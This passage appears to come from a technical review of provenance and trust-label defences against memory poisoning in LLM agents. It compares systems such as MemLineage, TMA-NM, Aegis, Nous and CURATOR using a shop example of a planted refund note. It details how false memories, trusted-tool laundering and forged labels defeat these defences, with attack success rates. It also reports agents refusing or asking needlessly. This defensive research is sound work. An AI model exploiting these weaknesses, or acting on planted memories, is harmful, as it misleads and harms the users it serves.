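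Trusted tools are a harder problem for MemLineage. Ouyang and Hou class the output of audited tools as "semi-trusted" and accept that an attacker may influence it, but none of their four trust levels matches that class. If the operator marks this output as trusted, outside content can come in through the tool with a trusted label.

### Binding authority to the original source

In Louck's TMA-NM design, a monitor outside the model labels each piece of content by the channel it arrived on, never by its wording. Content from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action, the agent's own notes can inform an answer, and outside content can't authorise anything by itself.

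Anything the agent derives from untrusted content keeps the untrusted label. When the agent calls a tool, the output takes the least trusted label among the inputs, so the monitor doesn't need to track what happens inside the tool. If an action depends on an untrusted value, either at least two independent trusted sources have to confirm the value, or the user has to give one-time approval for that exact action. The approval covers a specific tool, value and amount, so nobody can reuse it for a different payment.

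For m-402, the monitor would record that the agent wrote the note from a web page, and the note could not justify a refund. Ten more notes repeating the 60-day claim would not justify one either, because none of them is a trusted source.

The guarantee depends on the monitor labeling every source correctly when it arrives, which requires channels that outsiders can't impersonate. The attacker must also be unable to forge a label or the user's approval, and the confirming sources must be independent. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three confirmations brought the success rate back to zero.

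A compromised trusted tool remains a weak point. The two-source rule, which Louck presents as a limit on the damage, applies in the published algorithm only to values from untrusted items. If the compromised tool itself supplies a false value, that value already counts as trusted and needs no confirmation.

A tool can also pass on outside content without being compromised. The shop's order lookup takes only an order number, but a field in its result might contain delivery instructions that the customer typed. If the lookup is on the list of trusted tools, the whole result would count as trusted under Louck's rule. To prevent this, the shop would have to take the lookup off the list or label each field separately, and Louck leaves labels for individual fields to future work.

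*Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026), an independent evaluation of memory systems, calls Louck's laundering channels real and reports a leak through one of them in its own tests. It also reports a simpler partial remedy, which is to store outside claims as claims and record who made them. A memory system that did this repeated none of the planted falsehoods as fact in 42 trials, and neither did a model that read the original transcript. The planted texts were not adapted to the defence. In the shop's case, a note that read "The maker offers 60-day refunds on its own sales" might have prevented the mistake without a trust label.

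### How much the designs differ

For notes that the agent writes itself, Louck's rule gives the same result as MemLineage with a weight of 1 for everything in the prompt, so the note takes the least trusted label of anything the agent read. Louck says that a lineage system that carried the original label along in this way would be an example of TMA-NM rather than a rival to it. The main difference is whether a system may drop a label because a model judged the source unimportant.

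Xu and colleagues take a middle course by labelling each claim in a note separately. A claim gets no more authority than its least trusted supporting source, so one untrusted sentence doesn't lower the label of a whole summary. The program has to work out which sources support each claim, and if it can't decide, it keeps all the candidate sources and uses their lowest label. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) uses the lower of two trust scores, one based on content and one on origin, so a convincing text can't raise the score of an unreliable source.

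All these designs fail if the labels are wrong at the start. Xu and colleagues tested how their own design handles missing and false labels. When 20% of the source information was missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through dropped to 81.4%. False labels were more dangerous, since 8.8% of attacks succeeded when an attacker could forge 10% of the user confirmations.

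### Correcting a label and removing a source

If trust labels could only be lowered, useful information would eventually become unusable. The maker's page might also list the correct battery type, and the shop may want its agent to rely on that. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a strict procedure in which the program shows a reviewer the untrusted text and, if the reviewer confirms it, saves a new trusted copy. The original stays untrusted, so an auditor can see both where the text came from and that somebody approved it. A manager who saw only the wording of m-402 could easily approve it by mistake, so the shop should display the web page next to it.

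Lineage also helps when the shop finds out that a source was bad. Motwani withdrew every document that had planted false content in an agent's memory. When the sources of the agent's notes were recorded, this removed all the planted items it had saved. Without recorded sources, 67% to 93% of them remained, depending on the model, because the notes didn't show where they came from. But the labels in that experiment covered everything the agent wrote in a session after reading an outside document, so withdrawing the document could also delete good notes, which Motwani didn't count.

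*MAP-Graph* (2026), a memory system for teams of agents, keeps derived memories when someone withdraws their source. It marks them all as affected and blocks high-risk actions that depend on any of them. The shop could treat m-402 and its descendants this way until somebody checks which of them are wrong.

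## Experiments on using source labels in memory: protection and cost

A memory system can use a source label in two ways. It can rank memories from untrusted sources lower when the agent searches its memory, so fewer reach the prompt. Or it can let them into the prompt but limit which actions they may justify, as MemLineage and Louck's design do.

Suppose the shop's agent saved two notes from the headphone maker's page, one on the battery type and one on the 60-day refund period (m-402). Ranking pushes both notes down the search results, so a customer who asks about batteries may get no answer. A limit on actions lets the agent answer her but stops it from using m-402 to justify a refund. However, if the page gives the wrong battery type, the agent will repeat the mistake, because answering a question isn't a restricted action.

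### Ranking by source

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested ranking in Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. For a query *q*, Aegis gives each memory *m* the score

score(*m*) = *w*ₛ · sim(*q*, *m*) + *w*ₜ · *τ*(*m*) + *w*ₑ · *e*(*m*) + *w*_d · *d*(*m*) + *w*ₚ · *p*(*m*)

Here sim, which is at most 1, is the similarity in meaning between the memory and the query. The trust value *τ* depends only on the channel the memory arrived through. It is 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages, 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 1 for the most trusted of the five levels. The other three terms cover how useful the memory has been, its age and other data about its origin. Each *w* is a weight. In the test, the agent received the 15 memories with the highest scores.

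Because the terms are added together, high similarity can offset a low trust value. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted memory outranks one from the user's conversations when its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ. Aegis shipped with *w*ₜ = 0.15 and *w*ₛ = 0.60, so any difference above 0.175 was enough.

The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the evidence for each question among about 50 past chat sessions. Karunanidhi added three false memories per question, 1.2% of the store, and labelled them untrusted. These memories contained no instructions. Aegis also has a content filter for new memories. It caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a separate test but let all 360 false memories through.

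| Memory store | Correct answers out of 120 |
|---|---|
| No false memories | 102 |
| False memories, no ranking by source | 36 |
| False memories, original weights | 38 |
| False memories, *w*ₜ = 0.35 and *w*ₛ = 0.45 | 57 |

The paper's p = 0.80 compares the second and third rows. If ranking by source made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 80% of the time. So the defence Aegis shipped with had no measurable effect. The false memories closely resembled the questions, and their similarity scores were 0.32 higher than those of the genuine evidence, well above the 0.175 lead they needed.

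With the new weights, an untrusted memory needs a lead of 0.544. The change helped significantly (p = 0.0015), but the agent still got fewer than half the questions right.

### How a fixed penalty can shut out good memories

In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's agent which battery the headphones take. The agent's memory holds the note from the maker's page and a line from an earlier chat. Only the note answers the question. All other terms in the formula are equal for the two entries.

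| Memory | Trust value | Similarity | Score, original weights | Score, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery type, from the maker's page | 0 | 0.95 | 0.570 | 0.428 |
| "Asked if the headphones come in blue," from a chat | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |

Under the new weights, the irrelevant line ranks above the battery note. Better wording wouldn't change this, because the note would score only 0.450 even with a perfect similarity of 1. Any line from a user's chat with a similarity above about 0.46 therefore outranks every possible note from a web page.

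One such line only moves the battery note into second place, so the agent still receives it among its 15 memories. The agent no longer receives the note when 15 trusted memories have a similarity above 0.41, which is likely in a large store about headphones. A more typical note, with a similarity of 0.70, ranks below any trusted memory with a similarity above 0.16.

Karunanidhi tested this effect by removing the false memories and labelling the genuine evidence for all 120 questions as untrusted. The agent answered 103 questions correctly with ranking by source turned off, but only 5 with the new weights, because the ranking excluded all the evidence memories for every question. With those weights, the agent said it didn't know in 96% of its answers, so the ranking mostly kept it from answering rather than making it give false answers.

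This was a deliberate worst case. Karunanidhi expects the agent to lose about a tenth of its answers when a tenth of the evidence in the store comes from untrusted channels.

The penalty shut out all the genuine evidence in one test, but in the attack test, with the same weights, it still let some false memories through, presumably because they matched the questions so well. Their share of the retrieved memories fell from 20% to 8.8%.

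Ranking did better in a third test, in which Karunanidhi put the false memories back and also labelled about a fifth of the irrelevant chat as untrusted. The new weights raised the number of correct answers from 38 to 84. But the penalty removed irrelevant chat along with the false memories, which made the questions easier, so Karunanidhi treats this result as an upper limit.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work in a formula of this kind, at least for stores like this one, because a weight large enough to counteract an attacker's wording would also exclude ordinary untrusted memories. The argument is plausible, but the paper tests only two settings and one embedding model (the component that measures similarity). An intermediate weight might work in a store with more varied contents.

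### Reserving space instead

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the penalty with limits on how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources. For example, the program could fill 12 of the 15 places with trusted memories and reserve three for untrusted ones. A false memory couldn't take a trusted memory's place, however closely it matched the query, and the battery note would still have a chance of reaching the prompt. According to the paper, nobody has built or tested this.

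The paper's figures suggest that reserved space alone wouldn't be enough. Without ranking by source, false memories took up 20% of the 15 places, or three, so a quota of three could let them all in. In the third test, before the penalty applied, the genuine evidence reached the model for 99% of the questions, but the model also saw the false statements and got only 38 of 120 right. An agent with reserved places would probably also need to see which memories are untrusted.

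### Two systems with better results

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* reports a much stronger defence. Its system, Nous, caps trust at the lower of a source score and a content score, as described in the previous section. For each fact, such as which database a project uses, it keeps a probability for every possible value and updates these probabilities as reports arrive, rather than ranking memories.

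In a simulation, four trusted reports established a value, and then up to 50 false reports arrived through a channel with a source score of 0.2. The system that used source scores never adopted the false value. A system that kept the newest value always adopted it, and one that kept the most common value adopted it when the false reports outnumbered the trusted ones.

The update formula explains why sending more false reports didn't help against Nous. If a fact has two possible values, a report with trust *r* multiplies the odds of the value it supports by *r*/(1 − *r*). At a trust of 0.2 the multiplier is a quarter, so every false report makes the false value less likely. At 0.5 a report has no effect, and above 0.5 enough false reports will make the false value more likely than the true one. If the four trusted reports have a trust of 0.9 each, the odds are 6,561 to 1 in favour of the true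 value, and 44 false reports with a trust of 0.55 would outweigh them. This fits the paper's finding that the defence holds for channels with a trust of up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55.

The same arithmetic counts a true report from a poor source as evidence against its own claim. When a reliable correction came through a channel with a score of 0.3, accuracy dropped from 100% to 54%. Nous therefore has a milder form of the problem that ruined ranking in Aegis.

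Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, report good results without an obvious cost. Their system, CURATOR, manages memory on small devices such as robots, and it decides which entries to keep, share with other agents or accept from them. It scores each entry as

*ρ* = (*V* − *λH*) / *b*

where *V* is the entry's expected value, *H* its expected harm, *λ* the weight on harm and *b* its size in bytes. The harm includes a term for doubtful provenance. An agent that kept everything had an attack success rate of 0.75. CURATOR without the provenance term stayed near 0.8, and with the term the rate was 0. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was almost the same either way (0.605 with the term, 0.604 without).

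CURATOR's provenance term combines an entry's origin with how often the entry has reinforced itself across sessions and how much it reads like an instruction. The two additional measures probably explain most of the difference from Aegis, which applies the same trust penalty to everything from an untrusted channel. A useful tip from another agent also comes from outside, but it does well on these two measures, so CURATOR accepts it.

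Wu and colleagues removed all three signals at once, so the drop from 0.8 to 0 doesn't show how much the origin contributed. The false statements in the Aegis test also contained no instructions, and CURATOR might well have accepted them.

### Forged origins

All of these systems need labels that an attacker can't change. Karunanidhi assumes that attackers can't raise the trust level of what they write. In the Nous paper's simulation, attack success returns to 100% when a false report passes through a trusted tool and inherits the tool's score. It falls to 0% when the original source's label is carried through the tool, as in the designs of the previous section. The paper calls such tracking a requirement of the defence but doesn't implement it for real tools.

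CURATOR lost less protection when attackers made hostile entries look like the agent's own. Attack success rose to only 0.30 with 15 such entries in memory, because the other two signals still counted against them. Combining the signals also makes it hard to tell how well the origin signal works by itself.

### A detector that flagged ordinary work

A monitor could look for attacks in the agent's log instead of scoring each memory. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested a detector that looks for a retrieval from memory followed by an outgoing email. If an agent can reach hostile content only through a logged memory tool, an attack that sends data out has to leave this pattern, and all 289 successful attacks in the relevant tests did.

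Harmless sessions often trigger the detector too. Across 4,160 of them on 13 models, it flagged 24.7% when using memory was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of the alerts would be for actual attacks. Leong then tried flagging only emails to outside recipients, but the combined rule still flagged 58 of 129 legitimate business emails.

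An earlier version of the paper recommended the detector as a first filter, but the current version withdraws that advice. The shop's agent reads a customer's memory items before almost every refund, legitimate or not, so a logged retrieval shows that a memory was present but doesn't distinguish an attack from ordinary work.

The detector also misses any memory that the harness inserts without a tool call. Leong points out that an operator can fix this by logging such retrievals as separate spans, using a span type that OpenTelemetry already has.

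### Showing the model a label

The simplest way to limit actions is to show the model each memory's label and let it decide whether to act. Zhan and colleagues gave seven models a memory with no record of its source, along with a request that depended on that memory. The models took the action in 50.3% of the cases where the original source didn't permit it and 49.4% of those where it did, so they couldn't tell the two apart. With correct labels, the figures were 5.8% and 53.9%. Naming the source in the memory's text, without a label, helped much less, and the models still took the action in 40.5% of the cases where the source didn't permit it.

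Correct labels aren't always available, so Zhan and colleagues also had a model assign the labels. In a full run from conversation to action, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while the share of successful tasks stayed about the same, at 39.7% before and 40.0% after.

The results in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) are much more pessimistic. It found that agents follow confident wording whatever its source and ignore a passive source tag. Telling them to distrust their memory only made them stop making decisions.

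### Enforcing the label outside the model

Motwani compared labels that are only shown to the model with labels that a program enforces, using six models from four companies. The test simulates 60 sessions of an office assistant that pays invoices and sends reports for 20 invented companies. The user directly states 20 of the details the assistant needs. Another 15 genuine details arrive only in outside documents, such as a supplier's email, and so do 30 false or hostile items. Each model was tested on five versions of the workload, for a total of 150 false or hostile items per model.

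When the program enforces the labels, it follows these rules:

- A value that the user stated outranks any other.
- An untrusted memory can't start an action.
- If a requested action would use an untrusted value, the program shows the user the value and its source and asks for confirmation. An approved value then counts as the user's own statement.
- The program never merges trusted and untrusted entries.

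In both versions with labels, untrusted entries also expire after 20 sessions. The table shows how often a hostile item later led to a wrong action.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
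| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The results in the middle column help explain why earlier studies disagree about labels. When a trusted and an untrusted entry were both available and a model used one, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases. The models differed when only untrusted entries were available. For requests that required an action, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used one in 566 cases, while Llama used one in 347 of 349. An operator can't be sure in advance which kind of model it has, and the next version may behave differently.

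Enforcement depends on how the user answers the confirmation requests. The few attacks that succeeded on Llama did so because the simulated user approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of them, the attack success rate on Llama rose to 15%. It stayed at zero for Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku because they never proposed an untrusted value for an action, so the user had nothing to approve.

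The hostile texts followed simple fixed templates, so a determined attacker would probably do better against the first two versions. The test also counts only actions. With labels visible, Sonnet declined to act on untrusted memories but used them in 74 of 156 requests for a draft. If the shop's agent drafts replies for staff to send, the staff would still have to check facts drawn from those memories.

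### What enforcement costs when nobody attacks

Motwani also ran the workload without the hostile items to see how the defence affects ordinary use. The first three columns of figures show the share of requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user. The last three show what happened to the remaining requests under enforcement.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Correct after confirmation | Detail lost | Model asked the user |
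|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1% | 7% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 0% | 1% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 0% | 5% | 9% |

All six models end up at 86% because of how the workload is built. Each of the 15 genuine outside details requires one exchange with the user, the first time an action depends on it. After that, the detail counts as the user's own statement. Fifteen exchanges in 105 requests is 14%. If the same 15 details served 1,050 requests, the share would be 1.4%, so the number of exchanges depends on how many outside facts an agent needs, not on how much work it does with them.

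What the user is asked depends on the model. Llama would use the supplier's account number from an email, so the program has the user confirm it, about ten times per 100 requests. Sonnet responds to the label by requesting the number from the user. This request is unnecessary because the right number is already in memory, but Sonnet cannot determine that. A confirmation is probably less work for the user, who only has to check a value and its source.

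A detail counts as lost when no entry with the right value is left to retrieve. Some lost details had expired before the agent needed them, and the models never saved others. For example, Luna saved none of the eight genuine payout accounts it read about in outside documents. Not saving details from outside documents helps against attacks, but it also loses genuine ones, even with no defence turned on.

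These costs assume a user who always knows the right value and gives it at once. A real user might be away, or might copy a wrong value from the same false email.

### Merging trusted and untrusted entries

Surprisingly, the share of requests that Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed without help was 11 to 16 percentage points lower when the labels were only visible (the "Labels shown" column) than when the program enforced them.

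Merging causes the difference. Suppose the headphones customer tells the agent that she lives in York, and an email from the courier also gives a York address. The system tidies its memory every few sessions, and when it next does so, it merges the two entries. Like Zep's merged facts, the new entry has two sources, and the system gives it the lower of the two trust labels and the earlier of the two expiry dates. The agent therefore treats the address as unconfirmed and asks the customer where she lives. She answers, the system merges her answer with the untrusted entry, and the agent asks again.

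In Motwani's test without enforcement, 55 of Sonnet's 130 exchanges with the user were about a detail the user had already supplied, as were 80 of Gemini's 155 and 54 of Haiku's 129. With enforcement, which keeps the two kinds of entry apart, there were no such repeat exchanges.

Merging also weakened the defence under attack. If the user's account number was merged into an untrusted entry, the model no longer had a trusted number to prefer. Sonnet's requests lacked needed details 12% of the time with visible labels and 2% with enforcement.

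Zhan and colleagues tried a stricter version, in which every memory got the least trusted label of any source in the conversation. The agents mostly stopped acting on their memory, so unauthorised actions fell to 5.1%, but the agents also completed fewer tasks.

Filtering out whole records has a similar effect. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested agents that have to remember who may approve what in purchasing, security and finance. The memory errors came from ordinary mistakes in updating it, not from an attacker. Their filter applied the every-source rule from the consent example, keeping a permission only if every source it cited was allowed to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, partly because the filter deleted valid permissions that also cited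 a colleague.

The filter also missed records that cited the right manager but misstated the permission. For example, if a manager approves lunches and coffee and later withdraws approval for coffee, a note that omits the change still cites the right manager.

Rebuilding the memory from the complete history at regular intervals worked better. In Cerruti and colleagues' tests, it cut unauthorised actions from an average of 27.7% to 4.3% without reducing legitimate ones. The model that writes the memory needed up to three times as much input text, and rebuilding is possible only if the system still has the original conversations. The benefit can also fade quickly. In one small purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

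### Expiry and retraction

An expiry date limits how long a false memory can do damage, but it also removes genuine details that nobody has needed yet, because the program can't distinguish them from false ones. In Motwani's workload, requests that could trigger a hostile item came between 1 and 40 sessions after the agent read it, so expiry after 20 sessions can protect only against the later requests. Confirmation protects useful details because an approved value no longer expires. Llama, which triggered the most confirmations, was missing fewer details with enforcement (4%) than with visible labels alone (7%).

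Once the operator knows a source was bad, it can retract everything that came from that source. The program searches for the source's identifier in each memory's list of sources. If the shop retracts the maker's page, the program can find note m-402 because it lists m-401, the page's own entry, as a parent. If the agent had saved only the sentence "Full refunds on these headphones within 60 days," a search for the page would find nothing.

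This is why retraction had no effect in Motwani's runs without recorded sources. Most of the hostile notes remained, and later entries had already overwritten the rest.

An approved value also needs the identifier. If a manager confirms an account number from a supplier's email, the memory will store it as the manager's own statement. If the email turns out to be fraudulent, the shop can find that statement only if the program saved the link to the email with the approval.
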